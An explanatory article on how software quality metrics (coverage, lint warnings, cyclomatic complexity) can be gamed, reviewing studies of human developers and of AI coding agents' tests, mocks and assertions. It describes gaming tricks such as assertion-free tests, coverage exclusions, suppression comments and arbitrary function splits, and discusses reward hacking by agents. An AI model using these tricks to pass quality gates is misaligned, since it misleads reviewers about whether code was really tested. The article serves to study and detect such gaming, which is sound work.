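# How AI coding agents game software quality metrics, and what detects it

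## What do coverage, lint and complexity scores measure, and how can they mislead?

Software quality metrics are numbers that a tool computes from source code or a test run. Teams use them as a rough guide to whether code is correct, well tested and easy to change. Coverage is the share of the code that runs when the tests run. A linter reads code without running it and reports suspicious or non-standard passages, and teams count its warnings. Complexity scores count the decisions inside a function. None of these numbers measures quality directly, and programmers have long known ways to improve them without improving the code.

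Coding agents now write much of the code that these metrics measure. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Metric gaming means raising a quality score, intentionally or not, without improving the property the score stands for. Degraded code is code or tests that behave worse, catch fewer bugs or are harder to maintain than before, while the metrics stay level or improve.

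### From a proposed change to a merge

On most teams, programmers and agents change the shared code through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes. A server checks each pull request by running tests, which are small programs that call the code. Tests contain assertions, statements that fail the test if a result differs from the expected one. The checks may also include measuring coverage, running the linter and computing complexity. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project's owners can require approving reviews and passing checks before anyone merges, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains.

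A quality gate turns the scores into a single pass or fail. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates* lists four conditions in the default gate of SonarQube, its code analysis product. New code must introduce no issues. Someone must have reviewed every new "security hotspot", a passage that needs a human security check. Tests must cover at least 80% of the new code, and at most 3% of it may be duplication. Failing the gate can block the merge. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* describes a newer gate for projects where agents write the code. This gate keeps the 80% and 3% thresholds, adds a condition on risky third-party libraries, and allows low-severity maintainability issues. Neither gate has a separate condition on complexity, though a team can add one.

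*Agentic Code Quality*, an essay that recommends Sonar to its readers, argues that agents write too much code for anyone to read, so automatic checks must do work that reviewers used to do. But a pass can mean less than it appears to. Sonar by default ignores the coverage condition until a change has at least 20 new lines to cover, because a few lines can swing the percentage too much in a very small change. A 15-line change can therefore pass with no tests. GitHub accepts a required check whose status is "skipped" or "neutral" as well as one that succeeded. Any person or program with write access can also set a check's status, unless the owners tie that check to a specific app.

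### Coverage

The common forms of coverage are all simple ratios:

- line coverage = lines that ran ÷ lines that could run
- branch coverage = branches taken ÷ branches in the code
- diff coverage = added or edited lines that ran ÷ added or edited lines that could run

A branch is one of the directions a program can take at a decision. *Branch coverage measurement*, part of the manual for the Python tool Coverage.py, shows how tests can run every line but miss a branch. Its example function sets y to 10 if x is true, then returns y. A single test with x equal to 1 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is lower because no test makes the condition false. The test therefore misses a bug. When x is false, the program crashes because it tries to return y before y has a value.

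Diff coverage, which Codecov's *Coverage Percentages* calls patch coverage, applies the line ratio only to new changes. It suits a team with a large untested codebase that wants to hold those changes to a higher standard than the old code could meet.

All of these stand in for how thoroughly the tests check the code. What they record is that the code ran. Consider a shop that charges 5 for delivery, except on orders of at least 50 and on any order from a member:

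```python
def fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50 or member:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suite A calls fee(60, False) and fee(10, False) and asserts nothing. Suite B makes the same two calls and asserts that the results are 0 and 5. The first call returns 0 from inside the "if", and the second skips the "if" body and returns 5. Both suites run every line and take both branches, so both score 100% on line and branch coverage.

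Now suppose someone swaps the 0 and the 5, so that the shop charges for large orders and delivers small ones free. Suite B fails, but Suite A still passes because it can fail only if the function crashes. The coverage report is the same for both suites, before and after the mistake. Van Deursen (2013) concludes in *Test Coverage* that a coverage figure can show that a set of tests is inadequate but never that it is adequate. Tests establish nothing about code they don't run, and even full coverage doesn't show what they check about the code they do run.

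Suite B also misses bugs. Neither of its calls involves a member, so if a programmer deleted "or member" from the function, B would still pass with 100% coverage, even though members with small orders would start paying. B would also miss a change from "at least 50" to "more than 50". *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) makes the general point that tests with only ordinary inputs can reach the same line coverage as tests that also try boundary values.

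Stricter kinds of coverage close part of the gap. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) includes one called modified condition coverage, which requires 2ⁿ test cases for a decision with n conditions. The decision in `fee` has two conditions, so it needs four cases, and suites A and B supply two. The four cases would include a member with a small order. But they don't have to include an order of exactly 50, and four calls with no assertions would also satisfy the criterion.

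Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, then used mutation testing to measure how many small, deliberate faults each suite detected. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage simply because they contain more tests, so a fair comparison has to hold suite size constant. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but unsuitable as a target.

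Results are more mixed for tests written by language models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the analysis on 101,123 tests from 11 models. Among suites from the same model, the correlation between coverage and detection of deliberately inserted faults was mostly below 0.2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between models was much stronger, reaching 0.82 for branch coverage, although that figure rests on only 13 data points. Coverage was therefore informative for comparing models when the code they received was correct. When that code already contained a bug, coverage was no longer a reliable sign that the tests would expose it. A merge gate is closer to the same-model comparison, because a team has usually already chosen its agent and wants to know whether a particular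 set of tests is good.

### Lint warnings

A linter looks for patterns that often accompany mistakes, such as a variable that nothing uses or an error that the program catches and ignores. A type checker infers what kind of value each variable can hold, such as a number or text, and reports operations that do not fit that kind of value. The score is usually a count of warnings, and many gates reject changes that add any.

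A suppression is a comment, annotation or setting that stops the tool from reporting a warning. In Python, for instance, a "noqa" comment silences common linters on one line, and "type: ignore" does the same for type checkers. The count that reaches the gate is therefore:

warnings reported = warnings found − warnings suppressed

This number is used as a proxy for the absence of common mistakes and, more loosely, for readable code. It doesn't measure whether the program does what it is supposed to do. A linter has no information about the shop's prices, so it reports no problems in the version of fee with 0 and 5 swapped.

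The count in the formula can also fall without the bug being fixed. Suppose a web form passes the order total to `fee` as the text "60". Python cannot compare text with the number 50, so the call crashes. If `fee` declares that `total` must be a number, a type checker will report the faulty call before anyone runs it. Converting the text to a number removes the warning and fixes the crash. The programmer can also bring the count to zero by suppressing the warning or by loosening the declaration to `Any`, which turns off type checking for `total`, but the form will still crash.

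### Cyclomatic complexity

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed cyclomatic complexity as a way to decide when a piece of code needs breaking up. The method treats a program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. With e edges, n nodes and p separate routines, the complexity is:

v = e − n + 2p

For a single function, p is 1, and McCabe proved that the complexity equals the number of decision points plus one. It also equals the number of independent paths through the function, which is the size of the smallest set of paths that can be combined to build all the others. A testing guide from NIST, the US standards institute, calculates the complexity of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The function's graph has 15 edges and 14 nodes, so its complexity is 15 −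 14 + 2 = 3. Counting decision points also gives 3, because the function has one "if" and one loop, and the formula adds one.

By that count, fee scores 2. McCabe preferred to count each condition within a decision, because "A or B" is equivalent to two separate tests, and that gives fee a score of 3. Tools still differ in how they count, so a complexity limit is hard to interpret without knowing the tool's method. SciTools' *McCabe*, a reference page for one code analyser, lists plain, strict and modified versions of the measure.

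McCabe objected to limiting programs by length, because a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive "if" statements is short but has about 33.5 million possible paths. McCabe instead had programmers keep each module to a complexity of 10, a limit the paper describes as "reasonable, but not magical". Anyone who exceeded it had to split off subfunctions or redo the code, except for long lists of independent cases. In one real-time graphics system, McCabe found subroutines with complexities as high as 64, and the ranking by complexity closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the members had picked out those subroutines for being troublesome.

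Cyclomatic complexity is used as a proxy for how hard code is to understand, test and change, but it counts only decisions. McCabe showed that adding or removing ordinary statements doesn't change the score. Giving every variable a misleading name doesn't change it either. The score is also calculated one function at a time. The newsletter essay *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* points out that too many small functions can obscure how a whole module works, even when each function looks simple.

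Splitting a function can bring it under the complexity limit without removing any decisions. By McCabe's measure, a function with 12 decisions scores 13, which is over the limit. If it is split into two functions with six decisions each, both score 7 and pass, although the total, which is the sum of the two scores, rises to 14. This is the repair McCabe had in mind if each half does one intelligible job. But if the cut falls at an arbitrary line, a reader must follow the same 12 decisions and also keep track of what passes between the halves.

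### The cheapest way to improve each score

Most of the edits that cheaply improve a score also have a proper use, which is why a rule against them would not work.

| Edit | Effect on the score | When the same edit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add tests without assertions | Coverage rises | The test is meant only to show that the code does not crash |
| Exclude code from coverage | Untested lines leave the calculation | The code runs only during debugging |
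| Suppress a warning | The warning count falls | The warning is a false alarm |
| Loosen a type | The type checker has less to compare | The kind of value is truly unknown in advance |
| Delete code | Its warnings and untested lines disappear | Nothing uses the code |
| Split a function | Each part falls below the complexity limit | Each part does a job of its own |

Coverage exclusions can raise the score without any new test. Coverage.py leaves out of its report any line with the comment "pragma: no cover". Suppose fee has only one test, fee(60, False). Two of the three lines in its body run, for 67% line coverage, and the test takes one of two branches. Adding the comment to "return 5" raises line coverage to 100%, two lines out of two. The tool also stops counting the "if" as a branch, because only one of its outcomes remains in the report. The function now looks fully covered, though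 no test has run the line that charges the customer. The manual's examples are harmless, such as logging code that runs only during debugging.

Deleting code also changes the coverage percentage. Codecov gives the example of a project where tests cover 9 of 10 lines. A pull request adds one covered line and removes three covered ones, leaving 7 of 8, so coverage drops from 90% to 87.5% even though no test has become worse. Removing the one uncovered line from the original project would instead raise coverage to 100%. That is a useful cleanup if the line was dead code, but if it handled a rare error, the program loses that error handling.

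Changing the metric can be even easier. NIST describes a developer who began reporting a "modified" complexity, which divided the usual score by the number of branches in multiway decisions. Under that rule, adding a ten-way decision that did nothing could lower a function's score from 90 to 10.

### Goodhart's law and three cases that look alike

The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* separates a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, people have an incentive to game the metric, for example by closing bug reports without fixing the bugs. The strong version is that even honest pursuit of a metric does harm if taken far enough, because the metric only approximates the goal. So a bad test written under a coverage target isn't necessarily dishonest.

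A suppression comment can be legitimate. For example, a linter may report a variable as unused when another part of the system reads it at run time. If the programmer suppresses that false warning, the code is no worse and the warning count is more accurate.

The same comment can also become harmful through drift, in which a score stops reflecting the property it is meant to measure without anyone intending it. For example, a later change might introduce a real fault on that line, which the old suppression then hides. Whole gates can fail this way. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed for about two weeks while many of its checks were not running. Because a database was not ready, neither of the two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of eight consistency checks did. The gate passed because the checks that produced a result showed no violations. Jeon fixed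 it by comparing the number of checks run with the number expected and adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The next build failed immediately. This is one engineer's account of a system that outsiders cannot inspect, and Jeon makes no claim about how common such failures are, but it shows that a gate can give a perfect score with checks missing even when no one is gaming it.

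The remaining case is deliberate gaming, where someone knows the warning is correct and suppresses it to pass the gate. With coverage, they would write Suite A because the threshold is 80% and assertions take time to write. Van Deursen says the incentive to write useless tests is the main reason developers are wary of managers who use coverage numbers.

The code alone usually cannot establish intent. Suite A, for example, might be an honest check for crashes, a draft whose author forgot the assertions, or an attempt to get past the gate. The code can show that a test has no assertion or that a line carries a suppression, and the project's settings can show that the edit helped the code pass a gate. Establishing intent takes further evidence, such as a comment explaining the suppression, a message to a colleague, or an agent's record of its work. Similarly, the term "reward hacking" means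 that an AI system scores well on the measure it is optimised or graded on without doing the intended task, whether or not it planned to cheat.

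## How strong is the evidence that human developers game these metrics?

Developers often exclude code from coverage, merge changes that fail the coverage check and suppress lint warnings. Researchers have counted all three behaviours but have rarely measured the motives behind them. The closest thing to a direct test comes from university courses that graded students on coverage, where researchers knew the incentive and could check how well the students' tests caught faults. Evidence on the gaming of complexity metrics is the most limited.

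### Code that developers leave out of coverage

Andre Hora searched 55 Python projects for code that developers had told their coverage tool to ignore, and found 534 instances across 20 of them (reported in Wilson, 2021, *What Code is Deliberately Excluded From Test Coverage, and Why?*). Much of the excluded code was the kind the feature is meant for: code that cannot run during tests, code used only for debugging, and imports needed only on some operating systems.

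The most common reason for excluding code was that it was already untested (22%), followed by the code being low-level (20%) or complex (15%). The first reason is the closest to metric gaming, and a few such exclusions can be enough for a project to pass a coverage gate. For example, if tests run 780 of a project's 1,000 statements, coverage is 78%. Excluding 40 of the untested statements raises coverage to 81% (780 of 960), which passes an 80% gate.

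Hora's figures don't show how often that happened. The reasons came from commit messages and code comments, so they are ones developers were willing to let colleagues read. "Not tested" could be an honest label on old code that nobody plans to change, or it could be something a developer wrote to get past a quality gate.

The timing of the exclusions also doesn't show whether developers were gaming coverage. Three quarters of the excluded code was excluded from the day it was written, and the rest was excluded later, after a median of 24 days. Developers trying to raise falling total coverage might add exclusions late, but a gate on diff coverage, which counts only new and edited lines, gives them a reason to add exclusions as they write the code.

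Hora (2023), in *Excluding code from test coverage*, extended the work by examining how exclusions affect the coverage score. Exclusions can reduce the number of statements that tests are expected to cover, but well-chosen ones can also make a coverage report more accurate. The later study reports the same 534 exclusions, so it is a fuller account of the same evidence and not an independent confirmation. In 2021, Hora also proposed that coverage tools require an explanation for every exclusion. This would give researchers more information, though they would still depend on developers' honesty.

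Wilson also describes spending eight months building automated tests for a web application, which raised coverage above 90%. A year after Wilson left, the developers had disabled tests one by one as they changed features, and coverage was so low that they had stopped measuring it. Nobody in this story inflated the coverage score, though disabling tests does keep them from counting as failures.

### Developers who ignore the coverage check

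For *Running a Red Light* (2024), Sterk, Wessel and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2021 to 2,000 people who had contributed to projects that use Codecov. Of the 278 who completed it, more than 80% said they at least sometimes ignore a failing coverage check.

That figure is not evidence of gaming, because developers who ignore a failing check leave the bad score visible instead of making the check pass. If a team can merge despite the failure, its members have less need to game the score.

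The reasons people gave were mostly practical. Contributors, who submit changes, most often said that something else was more urgent, such as fixing a critical bug (27%). Maintainers, who review the changes, most often said that the drop in coverage was trivial (28%). Between a fifth and a quarter of each group mentioned code that is hard to test, and similar shares mentioned failures unrelated to the change. Better coverage wasn't worth the effort according to 12% of contributors and 6% of maintainers. One maintainer described a practice closer to Hora's exclusions. If the justification was good enough, the project would show the contributor how to exclude the line or file instead of merging with a failing check.

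Most respondents to the survey also reported that they sometimes write tests purely to improve coverage. This is a rare case of developers stating that the score itself was their aim, but the tests weren't necessarily bad. A report of uncovered lines can prompt someone to write a useful test, and Sterk and colleagues did not inspect the tests their respondents had written.

The survey also gives some idea of the incentive. Respondents ranked a failing check, which can block a merge, as the strongest of five ways a tool can encourage better coverage. Maintainers said they were more likely to approve a pull request that raises coverage, but contributors tended to doubt that higher coverage got their work accepted faster.

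When asked what they disliked about coverage tools, 53 of the 278 respondents (19%) complained that people treat the score as a measure of quality. One wrote that it can encourage "shoddy tests" that raise the number without covering the real uses of the code. These are opinions about how the metric affects developers in general. Respondents weren't admitting to gaming it themselves, and no one counted the shoddy tests. The researchers invited only people with more than 100 commits, which leaves out beginners, and about 14% of those invited finished the survey.

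### Students graded on coverage

Programming courses can provide evidence that surveys and code archives lack, because the teacher sets the incentive and hundreds of students write tests for the same assignment. Researchers can then run those tests against many real mistakes.

In *Comparing test quality measures for assessing student-written tests* (2014), Edwards and Shams ran students' tests against bugs that students had made in their own programs. The number of bugs a set of tests could reveal did not correlate strongly with its coverage or its mutation score, which is the share of small, deliberate faults that the tests catch. The best predictor was all-pairs testing, which runs each student's tests against every other student's program.

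Shams's later dissertation, *Automated Assessment of Student-written Tests Based on Defect-detection Capability*, compared ten measures using more than 36,500 known student errors and nearly two million test runs. Coverage again did not correlate strongly with the ability to find defects. Mutation analysis did better this time. A version that deletes statements from the program was the second-best predictor, behind all-pairs testing.

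So coverage was a poor measure of how good a student's tests were. That doesn't show the students were gaming it, because beginners also write weak tests when they don't yet know which inputs are likely to break a program. To separate the effect of grading from lack of skill, instructors would have to change what they grade and see whether the tests change.

Mansur, Shaffer and Edwards (2024), in *Mutating Matters*, studied a data structures course at Virginia Tech that changed how it graded students' tests. The course used coverage in the autumn semesters of 2019 to 2021, then mutation score in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Each semester, roughly 400 to 500 students wrote Java programs and their own tests over three to four weeks. The researchers picked four projects that were similar in both periods. They rescored all the tests with MuJava, a mutation tool the course had not used for grading,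 in case students had only learned to score well on the grading tool.

| Project | Mean MuJava score, graded on coverage | Mean MuJava score, graded on mutation | Mean program correctness, graded on coverage | Mean program correctness, graded on mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manager | 60% | 74% | 70% | 82% |
| Tree | 46% | 73% | 66% | 85% |
| External sorting | 72% | 79% | 69% | 86% |
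| Graph | 62% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

Correctness here is the weighted share of the teachers' hidden tests that a student's program passed. On every project, the students graded on mutation wrote tests that caught 7 to 27 percentage points more of the deliberate faults. One would expect this if a coverage grade gives students little reason to check results.

However, the students graded on mutation also had higher coverage. If the earlier students had focused on gaming coverage, they should at least have scored well on it, but they trailed on both measures. So at least part of the difference is probably that the later students tested more thoroughly overall. Mansur and colleagues acknowledge that the course also spent more time teaching mutation testing in those semesters, which may have contributed. Only the later students could have had help from ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022,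 after the earlier semesters.

Mansur and colleagues also tried to measure motive. They reasoned that once a program passes every hidden test, its author has nothing left to debug, so any further tests serve only to raise the grade. For each student they calculated:

credit-seeking share = lines of test code written after the program was perfect ÷ all lines of test code

A student who wrote 120 of their 200 lines of tests after reaching a perfect score would have a share of 0.6. By this measure, 10.1% of students showed "credit-seeking" behaviour when the course graded coverage, compared with 2.8% when it graded mutation.

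This measure infers motive from timing, so it can err in both directions. A conscientious student who finishes the program and then adds tests for safety can be mistaken for a credit-seeker, while a student who writes hollow tests early can be missed. Students in this course had a reason to do the latter, because the grading system withheld the results of the hidden tests until a student's own tests reached a 75% threshold. The 10.1% is therefore not an estimate of how many students gamed coverage. The researchers warn that the measure may not reflect students' real intentions.

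They do cite earlier research that describes gaming more directly, reporting that some students write "pathological" tests that run code only to get a high coverage grade. They also cite a 2010 study by Aaltonen, Ihantola and Seppälä, in which mutation testing exposed weaknesses in students' tests that coverage had missed. Together with the comparison of semesters, these findings are reasonable evidence that some students game coverage when it counts towards a grade. It is unclear how many do so, or how far the result applies to professionals, who may have to maintain the code they write.

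### Suppressed lint warnings

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that use the linter Pylint, or about one for every 900 lines of code. Salt alone had 3,200 of them, or 43% of the total, while fourteen projects had none. The count excludes warnings that teams turned off in their settings files, as 26 of the 46 projects did.

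The suppressions most often targeted naming and style conventions (36%), followed by code that catches errors too broadly (18%). Only 39 concerned security, but 767 (about 10%) were for warnings about possible bugs or crashes.

In ten projects that the researchers studied more closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) hid no warning. Some were no longer needed, for example because a developer had fixed the problem and forgotten to delete the comment. Another 99 stopped working because Pylint renamed the check they referred to. Deleting all 952 would not change the warning count, so they don't improve the score now, whatever the developers who wrote them intended. In one project, yapf, 136 of 138 suppressions hid no warning, compared with 3 of 104 in another, kedro.

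Leftover suppressions can do harm through drift, when they begin to hide new warnings. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through their projects' histories and found that 59 had done this, hiding at least 184 new warnings in all. In one file, a comment near the top first hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program and at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the new warnings appeared when someone other than the suppression's author edited the file.

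Hu and colleagues report that false alarms were the most common reason people suppressed warnings, at 34% of the cases they examined. That figure combines professional Python code with Java and JavaScript written by students, who had to justify every warning they left unfixed. A single flaw in one tool's handling of JavaScript produced 51 of the 158 false alarms. In the Python projects alone, 63 of the 206 suppressed warnings (31%) were false alarms. Developers accepted another 100 as correct but chose not to act on them, and most of those reflected a team's own coding conventions.

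An earlier study of Java code, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), appears to contradict this. It examined 1,425 projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, which search compiled Java programs for patterns that often indicate bugs. Only 168 suppressed warnings in settings files, and 91 did so in the code itself. The researchers judged the reason for each suppression in a random sample of each kind. False alarms made up just 5% of the settings-file sample and 4% of the code sample.

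| | Hu and colleagues, Python projects | Liargkovas and colleagues, Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Pylint | FindBugs and SpotBugs |
| Sample | 206 suppressed warnings | 368 suppressions from settings files, 340 from code |
| How they found the reason | Reading code changes and discussions, plus replies from 11 developers | Reading the code and the rule it broke |
| False alarms | 31% | 5% in settings files, 4% in code |
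| Correct warnings left for later or not worth the work | 13% | 27% in settings files, 34% in code |

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers sorted the cases. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category, "wrong tool assumption", for warnings that flag a real pattern that isn't a problem. For example, the tools warn about a Java class that defines when two objects are equal but doesn't define a matching hash code, a number that programs use to look objects up quickly. For some classes, the missing hash code makes no difference. This category made up 40% of the sample from settings files and 34% of the sample from code. Adding it to the false alarms gives 45% and 38%, which is more than in the Python projects. The two groupings still don't match exactly, because "wrong tool assumption" also includes warnings whose suggested fix would be over-engineered.

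The languages and methods probably matter too. Python programs often don't declare variable types as Java programs do, so Pylint has to infer more of them. Developers explaining their own suppressions may also judge them more favorably than a researcher reading the code later would.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to gaming. It covers suppressions where the tool was right, the developer left the code unchanged, and the warning disappeared from the count. The effect fits the definition of metric gaming, whatever the developer intended. These cases make up between about one in eight and one in three suppressions, depending on the study. In the sample of Java suppressions placed in the code itself, most of these warnings would have been easy to fix.

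Neither study separates projects where a warning blocks a merge from those where it is only advice, so the strength of the incentive is unknown. Hu and colleagues examined 23 commits that added suppressions and found that 17 also added new code, which they interpret as an explicit effort to reduce new warnings. Those developers wanted a clean report, and some may have been hiding a fault to get it, but others were dismissing a false alarm so that the next real warning would stand out. Hu and colleagues regard suppression as a normal way of working with an imperfect tool and advise developers not to feel bad about it.

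### Complexity limits

The same count provides some evidence on complexity. Of the 7,357 suppressions in the Python projects, 447 (6%) silenced warnings in a category that Hu and colleagues call code complexity. In those cases, developers exceeded a limit and turned off the warning instead of simplifying the code. Sometimes the limit may be too low. Codacy, the review service that the students in the study used, has a default complexity limit of 4, which a function with four "if" statements exceeds. The researchers suggest raising the limit to about 10, the figure McCabe proposed.

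The claim that developers split functions at arbitrary lines to get under a complexity limit has much weaker support than the claims about coverage and lint. Counts of suppressed complexity warnings don't measure this kind of splitting, so the claim rests on anecdote and a plausible inference from developers' incentive to meet the limit.

A drop in complexity is not by itself a sign of gaming. In the Virginia Tech course, students graded on mutation wrote less complex programs than those graded on coverage on all four projects, although complexity didn't count towards their grade. On the tree project, mean complexity was 119 for the mutation group and 220 for the coverage group. Mansur and colleagues suggest that students wrote simpler code because it was easier to test. The projects were similar but not identical, so differences between the assignments may also have contributed.

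Researchers could test the claim about splitting by counting the functions at each complexity score in projects with a limit of 10. If developers trim functions just enough to pass, unusually many should score 9 or 10 and unusually few 11 or 12. The pattern would be more convincing if it appeared only after a project adopted the limit. Even then, someone would have to read the functions to tell sensible splits from arbitrary ones.

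## Do agents write tests that raise coverage but check little?

Coding agents do write tests that raise coverage but check little, but the largest comparison with human work doesn't show that they do so more often than people. In Java projects, tests that agents help to add are slightly more likely to contain an explicit check than those people add without agents. Agents' tests also often fail to raise coverage of the new code at all, which wouldn't be expected if agents were gaming coverage. There is better evidence for three narrower problems: heavy use of mocks, tests that treat an existing bug as correct, and old tests that don't check the code's current behavior.

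### Tests that check only a mock

A mock is a stand-in object that replaces a real component during a test, such as a database or a payment service. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples charges customers with this function:

```python
def checkout(total, member, payments):
    amount = total + fee(total, member)
    payments.charge(amount)
```

A test shouldn't charge a real card, so it passes in a mock instead:

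```python
def test_checkout():
    payments = Mock()
    checkout(60, False, payments)
    payments.charge.assert_called_once()
```

The test runs every line of `checkout`, giving that function 100% line coverage, but it checks only that `charge` was called once. If a programmer swaps the 0 and the 5 in `fee`, this customer pays 65 instead of 60 and the test still passes. Changing the last line to `payments.charge.assert_called_once_with(60)` would catch the mistake with the same mock and coverage. Even then, the test depends on the mock behaving like the real service. A plain Python mock accepts calls to almost any method name, so if the payment company renamed `charge`, the test would keep passing even though the shop could no longer take payments.

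Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often agents add mocks. They examined about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They counted a commit as an agent's if its record named an agent as author or co-author. Among commits that added or edited tests, 36% of agents' commits introduced a mock (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of other commits (40,966 of 158,326).

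The gap narrows within individual projects. In 179 projects where agents were very active, the typical share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, a small effect by the researchers' measure. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. The comparison doesn't adjust for commit size, and a commit that adds more tests has more chances to include a mock.

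Some agents may add mocks because they were told to. The home-automation project Home Assistant instructs agents, in a file, to mock external services, and 61 of the 87 agent commits that touched its tests added mocks. The browser-use project tells agents never to mock anything except the language model, and Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks. Two projects are too few to establish a general effect, but they show that a high mock count can be what a team asked for.

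The researchers counted mocks but did not assess test quality, so their count also doesn't show how many of the tests check little. One of their examples, which they don't attribute to an agent, is a test from the machine-learning tool MLflow that asserts only that a mock was called once. Its name suggests it is meant to confirm that a certain input is optional. If so, it may only need to show that the code reaches the mock without an error.

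### Comparing agents and people in the same project

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, looked directly for checks in the tests. They collected 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Of these, 18,375 had traces of agent use, and the other 95,759 appeared to be human work. Every project had at least ten of each kind.

The researchers counted a test as having a check if it contained an assertion, verified a call to a mock, or declared that it expected an error. Of the tests added with agents, 6.4% had no check, compared with 10.6% of those added without agents. Among tests of the same length within the same project, the odds of having a check (the number of tests with a check divided by the number without) were 1.71 times as high for tests added with agents (95% interval 1.29 to 2.26). Tests with at least one assertion had almost the same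 average number of assertions, 2.39 with agents and 2.36 without.

Part of that advantage may exist because the researchers didn't count assertions inside helper functions, which human-authored tests call more often (24.8% against 20.6%). They also counted some verifications of mock calls as checks, so a Java version of `test_checkout` would count as having one.

Even so, Milanese and colleagues did not find that agents' tests create mocks more often. The odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.19, so the true difference could be in either direction. This doesn't contradict the higher figure from Hora and Robbes, who studied other languages and counted commits instead of individual tests.

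Comparing work within each project matters because agents and people don't contribute to the same projects in equal proportions. Here is an invented example with two projects, one that tests heavily and one that rarely does:

| Pull requests that change tests | Project A | Project B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| With agents | 17 of 20 (85%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

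Agents change tests more often in both projects, but they look much worse in the pooled figures because most of their work is in the project with weak testing habits.

The real data had a milder version of this problem. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all the pull requests, 60.1% of those with agents changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those without. For pull requests of equal size in a typical project, the shares were 55.0% and 45.8%. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, had pooled its data and concluded that the two groups include tests about equally often. The average is also a poor guide to any one project, because projects differ so much. Agents changed tests more often than people in 272 of the 391 projects and less often in 114.

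Pull requests with agents add tests more often than those without, but they less often modify existing tests (odds ratios of 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the context) or delete them (0.51 to 0.77). Deleting a failing test is a crude way to get a change through, so the lower deletion rate is mildly reassuring. It could also mean that agents leave obsolete tests for someone else to clean up.

When agents modified a test, they added an assertion more often than people did (23.5% of modified tests against 19.6%), but the researchers detected no difference in how often agents and people removed one. Few modified tests lost all their assertions: 458 in pull requests with agents (0.79%) and 1,658 in those without (0.49%). These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those projects agents removed all assertions from tests far more often than people did. The researchers didn't inspect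 these cases, and some may be harmless because the assertions were moved into helper functions.

Smaller studies have similar findings on assertions. Alves and Teixeira (2026) compared Python pull requests written by AI alone, by people alone, and by AI and people together. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, assertion quality was broadly similar in all three groups, while the AI-only pull requests had higher diff coverage.

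All this evidence concerns finished work. Milanese and colleagues included only merged pull requests, so reviewers may have already rejected the worst tests or asked for better assertions. Developers may also have written some of the tests in pull requests that agents contributed to. The results therefore describe the tests that projects accept from people working with agents. An agent working alone could write better or worse ones.

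### Tests that don't raise coverage

In pull requests that change only tests, agents' tests appear to run less code than tests written by people. Milanese and colleagues measured how much of each class the new or edited tests ran. (A class is a unit of Java code that groups related data and functions.) Tests from pull requests with agents covered 44.5% of the lines in the classes they exercised, compared with 55.6% for human-authored ones. If agents were writing tests to push up a coverage score, we would expect those tests to run a lot of code.

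The interval around that gap runs from 3.0 to 18.1 points. Only 11 projects had test-only pull requests both with agents (28 in total) and without (35). A narrow test may still check one behaviour well. In pull requests that changed both tests and other code, the researchers detected no difference in coverage.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, isolated what agents' tests contribute to diff coverage. For each merged pull request that changed both code and tests, they ran the project's whole test suite twice, once with the agent's test changes and once without them. This gives:

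gain = diff coverage with the agent's test changes − diff coverage without them

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests measured | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests with any gain | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

Average coverage rises in both Java and Python, but a minority of pull requests account for the whole increase. In Java, a common reason for the lack of a gain was that existing tests already ran every changed line (42.2% of cases). That explains little in Python, where 74.8% of the pull requests without a gain included new tests that failed to cover the agent's own changed lines.

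Dipongkor and colleagues don't establish why those Python tests missed their target. They had no human comparison group, so the figures don't show that agents are worse at this than people. Tests that miss their target are easier to catch than hollow ones, because a gate on diff coverage would flag new lines that no test runs but would accept `test_checkout`.

The same study found that half of the agents' pull requests that changed code (50.4%) included no test changes. Error handling was the code they most often left untested. Tests missed 81% of the new lines inside error-catching blocks in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines.

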